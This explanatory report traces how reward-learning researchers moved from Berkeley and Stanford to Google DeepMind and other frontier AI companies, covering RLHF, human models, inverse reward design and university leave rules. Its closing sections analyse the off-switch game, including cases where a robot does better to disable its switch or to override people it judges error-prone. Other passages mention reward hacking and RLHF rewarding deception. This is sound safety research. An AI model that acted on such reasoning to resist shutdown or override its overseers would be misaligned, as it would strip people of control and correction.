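# Reward-Learning Researchers Who Moved from Universities to Frontier AI Companies

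## What reward learning is and why AI companies hired its researchers

Reward learning is the branch of AI research that studies how a machine can work out what people want from their choices, demonstrations and corrections. It developed mainly in university robotics and AI groups, especially at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford. For most of its history it was a small specialty with little commercial use. That changed around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because OpenAI had used a reward-learning method to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Over the next few years, many of the field's professors and new PhDs went to work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some left their universities permanently, while others took leave or kept part-time posts.

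### Reward functions and human models

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or behaviour, which a learning system then tries to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error, the reward usually arrives step by step. The system takes an action, moves from one state to another and receives a reward for the transition. Training adjusts the system only to increase the expected total reward over the whole run, so it cannot correct the reward function if the designer left something out or gave it the wrong weight.

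Reward functions for driving are easy to get wrong. They have to cover progress toward the destination, collisions, traffic law, fuel, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car, and combine these into one number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning. In 13 of them, the reward function included rules of thumb about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of measuring only the results that good driving should achieve. One paper penalised changing lanes, so a car trained with that penalty would lose reward for moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside starts to behave unpredictably. Knox and colleagues acknowledged that the count of 13 involves some judgement, because designers do not always say which rewards they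 mean as hints and which as the real goal.

In reward learning, the machine has to optimise a reward function that it never observes directly, because the function is "in the person's head", as the Berkeley roboticist Dragan (2023) put it in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*. The machine therefore needs evidence, most of which comes in three forms. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and the machine looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. In preference learning, a person compares two options and says which is better. A person can also correct a robot in the middle of a movement, for instance by pushing its arm aside.

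None of this evidence is usable without some assumption about how wants turn into actions. Researchers call that assumption a human model. The usual one is "noisily rational" choice: people tend to pick the better option, and they do so more reliably the bigger the difference. For a choice between A and B the formula is

P(A over B) = exp(b·r(A)) / (exp(b·r(A)) + exp(b·r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and b measures how consistently the person picks the better one. Suppose A has reward 2, B has reward 1, and b is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, gives 0.73. The person picks A about 73% of the time. With b at zero the choice is a coin toss, and as b grows the person almost never errs. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same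 73%.

Reward learning uses the formula in reverse, working from an observed choice to the rewards that would have made it likely. If two guesses are equally plausible at first (A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, or the reverse), a single choice of A shifts the odds to 73 to 27 in favor of the first. More choices make the estimate more precise. In practice, the reward function is often a neural network, and training adjusts it until it predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

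Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same model applies to the other kinds of evidence. For a demonstration, the denominator sums over every path the person could have shown the robot, not just two. For a correction, it sums over every push the person could have given, after a further rule translates each push into the full movement that would follow from it. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the robot can discard the reward functions that favour the rug, but it learns nothing about the destination, because both paths end in the same place. A demonstration is more informative because the person could have led the robot anywhere and chose the goal.

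People do not choose this way. In the 2023 talk, Dragan called the noisily rational model "completely wrong", though still useful, and said plenty of evidence showed that a wrong model of human behavior produces a poor reward function. That weakness mattered less when researchers used the formula on a robot arm in a laboratory than it would once companies used it to shape products.

### From robot demonstrations to ChatGPT

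Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley in 2000. The method only works if somebody can perform the task. A person cannot easily demonstrate a gait for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts is better. From about 2010, several groups built systems that learned from such ratings or rankings. At the University of Texas at Austin, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. Dragan recalled working on "A versus B" questions in 2015 and 2016 with Dorsa Sadigh, then a Berkeley doctoral student, and described that work as what people later called RLHF.

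Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Only part of its origins can fairly be traced to Berkeley. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), made the method work at scale. The paper traces its basic approach to 2012 preference-learning work by Riad Akrour and others, and notes that its set-up is a special case of the assistance game, a 2016 Berkeley model in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows.

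Christiano and colleagues applied this approach at a larger scale. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict the picks using the formula above, modified to allow a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make slips even when the right answer is obvious. A second network learned to act to earn the predicted reward. Both networks trained at the same time, so new behaviour kept producing new clips to judge. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no obvious reward function.

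OpenAI researchers then moved the method from robots to text, first for continuing passages in a given style and for writing summaries. In March 2022 came InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that followed written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they made it in three steps, with a team of 40 contractors:

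1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model toward higher scores.

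The team could then go round again from the second step, collecting comparisons on the improved model. (In 2023 a Stanford group published direct preference optimization, which does without the separate reward model.)

The results were lopsided. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have stuck to a supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, and it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. ChatGPT followed eight months later, and *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2024 work, explains *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024)

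 ChatGPT's training by the same three steps.

This result mattered to companies for financial as well as safety reasons. Collecting tens of thousands of human judgements and turning them into a reward had done more to please users than making the model a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and that they did not know how well it would serve people who disagreed with one another. University reward-learning groups had spent years studying, in work on robots, whose choices count as evidence, what a choice reveals, and how far the reward goes astray when the model of human behaviour is wrong.

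AI companies may not have needed to hire professors to get RLHF. The 2017 paper lists OpenAI or DeepMind as the employer of five of its six authors, and InstructGPT came from OpenAI's own alignment team. The companies later wanted more people, including senior researchers who could run a group. When Dragan announced in December 2023 that she was taking leave to direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, she mentioned the company's "increased investment" in that work and invited her listeners to join her in the Bay Area. Her announcement is only weak evidence of why the whole industry hired such researchers, and company pay and computing power also attracted them.

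### The university groups in 2022

In this report, a reward-learning researcher is someone who published at a university on inferring reward functions from human behaviour or feedback, or on the models of humans used in that inference. The definition excludes professors who joined a company to work on other kinds of machine learning, and company researchers who learned the subject on the job. The report uses moves before 2022 only as a baseline.

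These researchers were most concentrated at Berkeley. Dragan ran the InterACT Lab, which develops algorithms for human-robot interaction. Brown's *AI agents that do what we want*, an account of a 2023 lecture, notes that she was also a co-principal investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell directed. Pieter Abbeel led a robot-learning group in the same department.

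At Stanford, Sadigh worked on robots that learn from people, and Chelsea Finn and Stefano Ermon had done early work on learning from demonstrations with large neural networks. Two of Dragan's former students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, ran their own groups. Knox and Stone, who were at Austin, were not part of this line of advisors and students.

Sadigh and Finn also earned their doctorates at Berkeley. Because so many of its group leaders trained in one department, the field has few places to find their replacements.

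The 2021 driving paper listed three of its five authors under both the University of Texas at Austin and a company, either the car-parts maker Bosch or Sony AI. Professors with industry ties were therefore not new, though neither company was a frontier AI developer.

### Kinds of move and the rules on leave

When a professor resigns, the department can look for a successor. A professor on leave works full-time for a company but keeps the university post, so the department can't permanently fill it. Professors on partial leave or joint appointments split their week between the university and the company, while a visiting post usually adds a temporary company role to a university job. Hiring new PhDs at graduation leaves no post empty, but it shrinks the pool from which universities pick future professors.

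Consulting is the arrangement that requires the least commitment, and both the University of California and Stanford University limit the days professors can spend on it. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) allows professors on academic-year appointments 39 days of outside professional work a year and requires prior approval for outside employment or a managerial position. Stanford's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* allows full-time faculty 13 days a quarter, forbids line management, and bars professors from involving their Stanford students in the consulting work. Under Stanford's formula, a professor on a half-time appointment may consult for 45.5 days a quarter. Neither university applies its day limit to professors on unpaid leave, so a professor who takes a full-time company job without resigning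 needs that leave.

Berkeley follows the University of California's systemwide rule, *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025). An unpaid leave lasts at most a year and generally ends by 30 June. The campus may renew it by up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely", and normally only for faculty with tenure or equivalent security. The rule sets no maximum number of renewals. The professor remains a university employee throughout the leave.

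Faculty members had objected to this in 2021, when the university was revising the rule to make clear that leave could serve "innovation and entrepreneurship". A Berkeley committee warned that long absences would shift teaching and mentoring onto colleagues and leave graduate students without timely supervision, and it wanted an upper limit. A committee at the Davis campus pointed out that even a twenty-year leave would not count as "indefinitely". As chair of the systemwide faculty senate, Horwitz (2022) passed these complaints to the administration in *Proposed Revisions to APM 759, Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* and asked for a more specific rule.

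The administration kept the phrase but required whoever approves a longer leave to consider its effect on the department's teaching, research and service, according to the University of California's *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual (APM) Section 759* (2022). The same document gave work at a for-profit company as an ordinary reason for leave. The new text took effect on 1 July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The San Francisco campus later told its health-sciences faculty, in *FAQs for HSCP members Leaves of Absence Without Pay* (2024), that such leave is not meant as a "trial" period before resigning for industry. That guidance does not bind Berkeley, and it is hard to enforce on someone who has not yet decided whether to resign.

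Stanford limits leave more firmly than Berkeley, where a professor can stay away for a third or fourth year if the campus keeps renewing the leave. Stanford Medicine's *Leaves* reproduces the rule from the university-wide faculty handbook. For faculty on twelve-month appointments, all leave should normally total no more than 24 months in seven years, and no unbroken absence may exceed 24 months. Faculty on nine-month appointments may be away for at most two academic years in a row. Partial leave counts proportionally toward the seven-year total but in full toward the limit on unbroken absence. Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh*, a faculty profile, lists a partial leave from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2027, which is exactly 24 months. As written, Stanford's rule requires a professor who reaches the two-year limit to come back, resign or negotiate a smaller appointment.

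## Anca Dragan: from a Berkeley robotics lab to safety at Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan trained as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and joined the Berkeley faculty in about 2015. She said in 2023 that robots had been "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Over eight years her InterACT Lab extended that work from robots to self-driving cars, recommender systems and language models. She also advised the self-driving company Waymo for about six years, according to her 2025 conference biography on Underline.

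### The move and the leave

In *Anca Dragan*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile from her time at Berkeley, Dragan called herself "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to "general AI" anytime soon. She worried more that capable but narrow tools could have catastrophic side effects. Brown reported that in October 2023 she still hoped to teach a new graduate course on AI models and people.

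Two months later, at the Alignment Workshop, a meeting of AI safety researchers, Dragan announced that she was taking leave to become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She explained that "with capability increases" it was time for her to work on alignment in industry as well. The job covered both the generative AI of the time and later generations. She would stay in the Bay Area and build a group there.

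The new organisation became public in February 2024. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented it as a rival to OpenAI's Superalignment division and described Dragan's role as spanning DeepMind and her Berkeley lab. According to Underline, by 2025 she led several teams responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models, Google's main AI models, and for ensuring that safety kept up as Gemini became more capable. In July 2026 she signed a public statement by employees of AI companies as "VP, AI Safety & Alignment, Google". That title comes from akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

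It is less clear whether Dragan is still on leave from Berkeley. The 2025 biography says she was on leave, but listings from the summer of 2026 show only that she kept her professorship. In July, FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* listed her as both a Google DeepMind director and a Berkeley associate professor. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, still described her as running InterACT in August, as did the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page in September. Pages like these are often out of date, and FAR.AI's profile did not yet include her new title at Google.

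Dragan is most likely still on leave from Berkeley. The University of California allows professors who are not on leave 39 days of outside work a year, which is too few for a vice-president's job. If her leave began around January 2024 and each period ended on 30 June, as is usual, Berkeley would have had to renew it for the third time in the summer of 2026.

### How a wrong human model leads to a wrong reward

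Dragan spent the rest of her 2023 talk on how a machine with the wrong model of humans can learn the wrong reward even from good data, a topic she said she was "obsessed with."

Under the noisily rational formula, a machine that misjudges how consistently a person chooses will also misjudge how strong their preferences are. When a person picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The formula sets that logarithm equal to b times the reward gap, where b is the person's consistency. If b is 1, A is worth 1 more than B. If the machine wrongly takes b to be 0.5, it infers a gap of 2, because a less consistent person would need a stronger preference to pick A as often.

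This mistake is harmless if it doubles every reward, because the ranking of options stays the same. It becomes harmful when people are more consistent about some things than others. Suppose someone values a saved minute at 1 and an unscratched floor at 1.5. They judge speed reliably, with b at 1, and pick the quicker of two robot paths 73% of the time. Scratches are hard to spot on video, so b is only 0.5 for those, and they pick the path that spares the floor about 68% of the time. A machine that assumes b is always 1 will infer that the floor is worth only 0.75. It will then scratch the floor to save a minute, even though the person would rather lose the minute.

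People also err in systematic ways, and those errors can mislead a learner more badly. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a short-sighted person who sees at most four steps ahead and heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid. The person never sees the reward at the top, but a learner that assumes noisily rational choice infers that the top reward cannot be much bigger. Across random decision problems and a driving simulation, using the wrong human model harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. The irrationality sometimes even helped when the learner modeled it correctly.

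Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how wrong the model can be before the reward learned from demonstrations becomes useless. Their learner chooses the reward settings under which its human model makes the observed actions most probable. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's true behaviour, which is zero when the model predicts the person's action probabilities exactly and grows as the predictions get worse.

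Their first result is a worst case for tasks where actions vary continuously, like a steering angle. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, a person could stay within that tolerance of the model in every situation and could easily have produced the demonstrations, yet want something very different from what the learner infers. The error can be half the range of possible rewards or more.

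Their simplest example has a person choosing one number between 0 and 1. A reward setting near 0 makes low numbers valuable, and a setting near 1 makes high numbers valuable. If the person picks 0.95, a learner that assumes noisily rational choice infers a setting near 1. But the person might fit that model except that, when the true setting is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than predicted to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.95. Their choice of 0.95 is then overwhelming evidence for a setting near 0. The learner gets the setting wrong by almost the whole scale, even though the window can be so narrow that the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour.

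Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points where someone collects data, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that rules out such cases. They found one called strong log-concavity. It requires that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward setting, form a dome that bends downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, c. Once a rising reward has made an action less likely, a further rise cannot make it likely again. In their example, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla would not switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding.

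Under that condition they proved a guarantee:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The average on the right covers only the situations that the person actually meets. When data are plentiful, the learner picks the reward that best explains the data under its own human model. No combination of human model and reward explains the data better than the true pair, so under the learner's model the true reward scores below the best reward by no more than the model error. Because the curve bends by at least c, a reward with nearly the best score must be close to the best one, which gives the bound. If c is 1 and the model error is 0.02, the typical reward error is at most 0.2. Halving the model error lowers that limit to about 0.14, though in a particular case a better human model could still give a slightly worse reward.

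Hong and colleagues showed that for two common biases, short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to one's actions, the model error grows at most in proportion to the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. For mistaken beliefs, it includes 1/(1−γ)², where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the present one. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks in which distant consequences matter.

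The experiments were more encouraging than the worst case, because small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward in every environment tested. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person headed for a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearer, smaller prize. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly overconfident or short-sighted and measured how far the inferred value drifted. They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad whose position the learner has to infer.

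They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a network to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the learner's model of the human from near-perfect play toward the imitation. As they did, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved.

This is weak evidence for a claim about people in general. The ten players seem to have come from Dragan's lab and the wider Berkeley AI group, and in each task the unknown reward was a single number. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the data. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the log-concavity condition, and warned that people who rely on the guarantee where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad rewards without knowing it. Companies' reward models are large neural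 networks, which do not satisfy the condition in general.

In the 2023 talk, Dragan acknowledged that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". She said that years of trying to model people had brought her only a little progress, and that she now hoped large AI models, which have learned a great deal about human behaviour, could help.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

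Dragan's group argued that a robot needs a model of humans even when someone specifies its task directly with a reward function, because the person who writes the function makes mistakes. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

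In their example, a designer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land that has only dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which her reward function does not mention. If the robot takes the function literally, it drives straight through. But a reward function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so her choice of function gives no information about how the robot should treat lava.

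The method turns this into a probability. Designers are likelier to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour that they would truly value in the test setting:

P(stated reward, given true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in testing)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, much as b measures a chooser's consistency. The robot inverts the formula to infer which true rewards could have led Alice to write the reward function she did. An exact calculation would compare her function with every other function she might have written and solve a planning problem for each, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in testing under the stated reward, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated this behaviour β times.

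The robot also needs a cautious way to act on the result. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely, by the robot's estimate, to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward would cross the lava whenever this saved a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the three values, −10, so it would go around.

In simulation, the method steered robots away from lava far more reliably than following the designer's reward literally did. It also helped with reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer never intended. When two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting ones afterwards, the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. Both the cautious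 robot and the literal one did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the terrain had already been sorted into those three types.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggested that it ask the designer instead. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) built such a system in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. It asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions whose answers should reveal the most. It clearly outperformed the original method in new environments.

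Inverse reward design still depends on a model of a human, in this case the designer. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) treats the designer's errors as random and says the method would need to allow for systematic ones. A designer who always forgets the same kind of hazard would mislead it much as a short-sighted demonstrator misleads inverse reinforcement learning.

### What carried over to Google DeepMind

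Rohin Shah, joint first author of the 2018 paper, is also first author of the fullest public account of Google DeepMind's safety plans under Dragan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) described in more than 100 pages how the company planned to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. It concentrated on misuse, in which a person uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.

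The paper has 30 authors, at least three of whom have a background in reward learning at Berkeley. Dragan is listed last, the usual place for the head of a group. Shah worked at Berkeley on inverse reward design, learning people's biases, and assistance games. The third is Scott Emmons, whose earlier work with Russell and Dragan is cited in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). Another author, Noah Goodman, worked elsewhere on inferring the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent.

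Three in 30 is a small share, but two of the three held senior positions. FAR.AI's profile of Shah lists him as AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead at the company. Dragan did not bring him there, since by 2023 he had already joined DeepMind and was publishing with several of the 2025 paper's other authors. Some Berkeley reward learning would therefore have reached the company without her.

Four proposals in the paper cite work from Berkeley:

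- **Correcting for raters' biases.** People who rate AI answers may favour longer ones or ones that match their own opinions. Shah and colleagues suggest using a model of human behaviour to work back from a biased rating to what the rater would want on reflection. As an "ambitious" version they cite Shah's 2019 Berkeley work with Dragan, which tried to learn the biases from data and found this difficult without prior knowledge.
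- **Getting more from each judgement.** A comparison of two answers yields at most about one bit of information, however much thought went into it. Corrections and written comments could yield more, and here the paper cites Jeon and colleagues.
- **Keeping the system open to correction.** An AI that is unsure of its goal and learns it from people may have less reason to resist being corrected. This idea comes from CIRL, the Berkeley model in which only the person knows the shared reward.
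- **Asking before acting.** An AI agent could clarify what a user wants before it starts a task. The paper cites Shah's work on assistance and a 2023 dialogue paper from Dragan's lab.

These citations show that the four ideas influenced the company's published research plan, but not that Google used any of them to train Gemini. The paper also treats RLHF as a standard tool and credits it to Christiano and colleagues, whose work had ties to DeepMind long before Dragan arrived.

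The company's main approach to misalignment comes from outside reward learning, which infers people's wishes from their judgements. Shah and colleagues were more worried that people will be unable to judge the work of very capable systems at all. Their preferred remedy is debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018. Two copies of an AI point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judge decides between them. For example, a lawyer who can't quickly check a contract of several thousand pages can still check a few lines in which a second AI claims to have found a mistake.

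Shah and colleagues said they would focus most heavily on debate, though experiments had given mixed results. In tests by Kenton and others at the company, when the judge, a weaker AI, had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly beat simply asking the judge. Shah and colleagues' plans for interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), tests of dangerous capabilities and protecting models from theft do not come from reward learning either.

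Debate would not remove the need for a human model, because someone still has to interpret the judge's verdict. Shah and colleagues accept that bias affects every method of human oversight, but they postpone correcting it, as something to try "if this turns out to be a problem in practice". The subject that obsessed Dragan in December 2023 has a short subsection in the paper she oversaw 16 months later, which cites neither the sensitivity paper nor *Inverse Reward Design*.

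Some proposals resemble Berkeley ideas but can't be traced to them. Shah and colleagues want AI judges, the models that grade other models' outputs, to detect their own uncertainty and ask for guidance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the same of robots in 2017, but the 2025 paper draws here on general research into uncertainty in neural networks. It also discusses training systems to prepare for the worst case. This resembles the robot that goes around the lava, but the paper cites a 1954 work on decision theory and later research on training environments. Shah and Dragan knew the Berkeley versions well, so some influence is plausible, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it because other researchers reached similar ideas independently.

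Dragan's own statements support continuity between her work at Berkeley and Google in general terms. In *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, an undated talk abstract, she blamed the failures of reward models partly on features that are easier to learn than what people value, and partly on misread human feedback. The 2025 paper's account of raters and long answers makes a similar diagnosis. In her July 2025 lecture at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, she traced the question of what a system should optimise from robot arms to Gemini. She wrote in the abstract, *What to optimize for*, that her Berkeley experience was "coming in handy" at Google, but did not name a method she had brought with her.

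Her other public work for the company has mostly been about different subjects. The notes to *AI Safety...Ok Doomer*, a 2024 Google DeepMind podcast episode with Dragan, pointed listeners to the company's framework for severe risks and its tests for dangerous capabilities. By September 2026, she and Shah had written an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's outlet for long essays on advanced AI, arguing that developers should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception.

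### Reach, resources and the Berkeley lab

At Google, Dragan gained authority that no professor has. Her teams are responsible for the safety of widely used models and can test ideas on them before release. The sensitivity paper relied on ten volunteers and a computer game. With Google's data and computing power, a team could study how thousands of raters depart from the noisily rational formula and whether a better model of human behavior improves a real product. No published work yet shows that Google has done this, and the 2025 paper suggests that it was not a priority.

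Her authority also depends on the company. In 2026 Google moved a separate 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which reported fears that the team would lose access and independence. Dragan's organisation did not move, but a company can reorganise its safety staff more easily than a university can reorganise a tenured professor's lab.

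Dragan's move has been a real but partial loss for Berkeley. Research has continued under her name. Her publication list, *Anca D. Dragan*, includes 2025 papers on training AI agents to empower people and on letting users steer recommender systems in plain language, alongside Google DeepMind's safety papers. But publications are weak evidence of how often her students saw her, and many papers appear a year or more after the work begins. While she is on leave, Berkeley cannot permanently fill her post.

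The move probably helped the safety of current AI models, because Dragan had spent years studying how stated goals go wrong and now led safety at one of the few companies where such mistakes affect very large numbers of people. It probably set back research on human models, at least up to 2025. Dragan had been one of that research's main advocates, her Berkeley group had only begun to work out when better models guarantee better rewards, and her new employer put most of its effort into other problems.

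## Assistance games and the four authors who proposed them

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley doctoral student, proposed it in 2016 with three professors there: Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. They hoped it would give machines a reason to accept correction from people. RLHF became the standard way to train AI assistants instead. Dragan has since gone to Google and Abbeel to Amazon, while Russell and Hadfield-Menell have stayed in universities.

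### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from two weaknesses in inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers may pursue the wrong goal. If it sees someone seek out coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot very little, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

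Formally, the game consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ after both have acted in state s
- Θ, the possible settings of the reward function, of which the true one, θ, describes what the person wants and only the person sees it
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
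- P₀(s₀, θ), the starting probabilities of each state and setting, which both players know
- γ, which sets how much later rewards count

At each step both players see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. Together they try to maximize the expected total reward. This gives the robot a reason to learn about θ and the person a reason to teach it, although the reward function includes neither aim. Alan Fern and others had studied a similar model in which the person was part of the robot's environment, but the Berkeley group made the person a player with a strategy.

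One of their examples shows that the best demonstration is not always the best way to do the task. A person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples. If the robot treats this as an expert demonstration, and began by considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

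In RLHF, learning and acting happen separately, and the developer trains the assistant as if the finished reward model were correct. In an assistance game, the machine considers a range of possible values of θ while it works and updates that range after everything the person does. This can make it worthwhile for the machine to ask, wait or let the person decide.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons to prefer assistance games to RLHF. RLHF usually rewards single replies that raters like, which discourages an assistant from asking a question first. It can also reward deception, because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, whether or not they approve of the result.

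### The off-switch game

The four authors then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In this game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct.

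- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and vetoes it if it is bad.

The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good. For a person who always chooses correctly, the general formula is

incentive to wait = min(P(good) × average gain if good, P(bad) × average loss if bad)

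Here the two terms are 6 and 4. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out well or badly. Nobody has to program the robot to obey. Earlier work by Nate Soares and others had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

The robot waits only because the person's decision carries information about what the action is worth. A robot that is uncertain but cannot learn anything more about its reward can replace its guesses with their average and behave as if it were sure. In the example, it would treat the action as worth 2 and go ahead. If something random, such as lightning, tripped the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

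### Objections and replies

A robot has less reason to defer if it allows for people making mistakes. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot should override anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than its own best guess.

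Sometimes a machine should override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. The problem is that the robot decides whom to override, using its own estimates of its accuracy and the person's.

Their calculations assumed noisily rational people, who err less when more is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The analysis lets a designer work out when a robot will defer, but it doesn't make the robot defer when its estimates are wrong.

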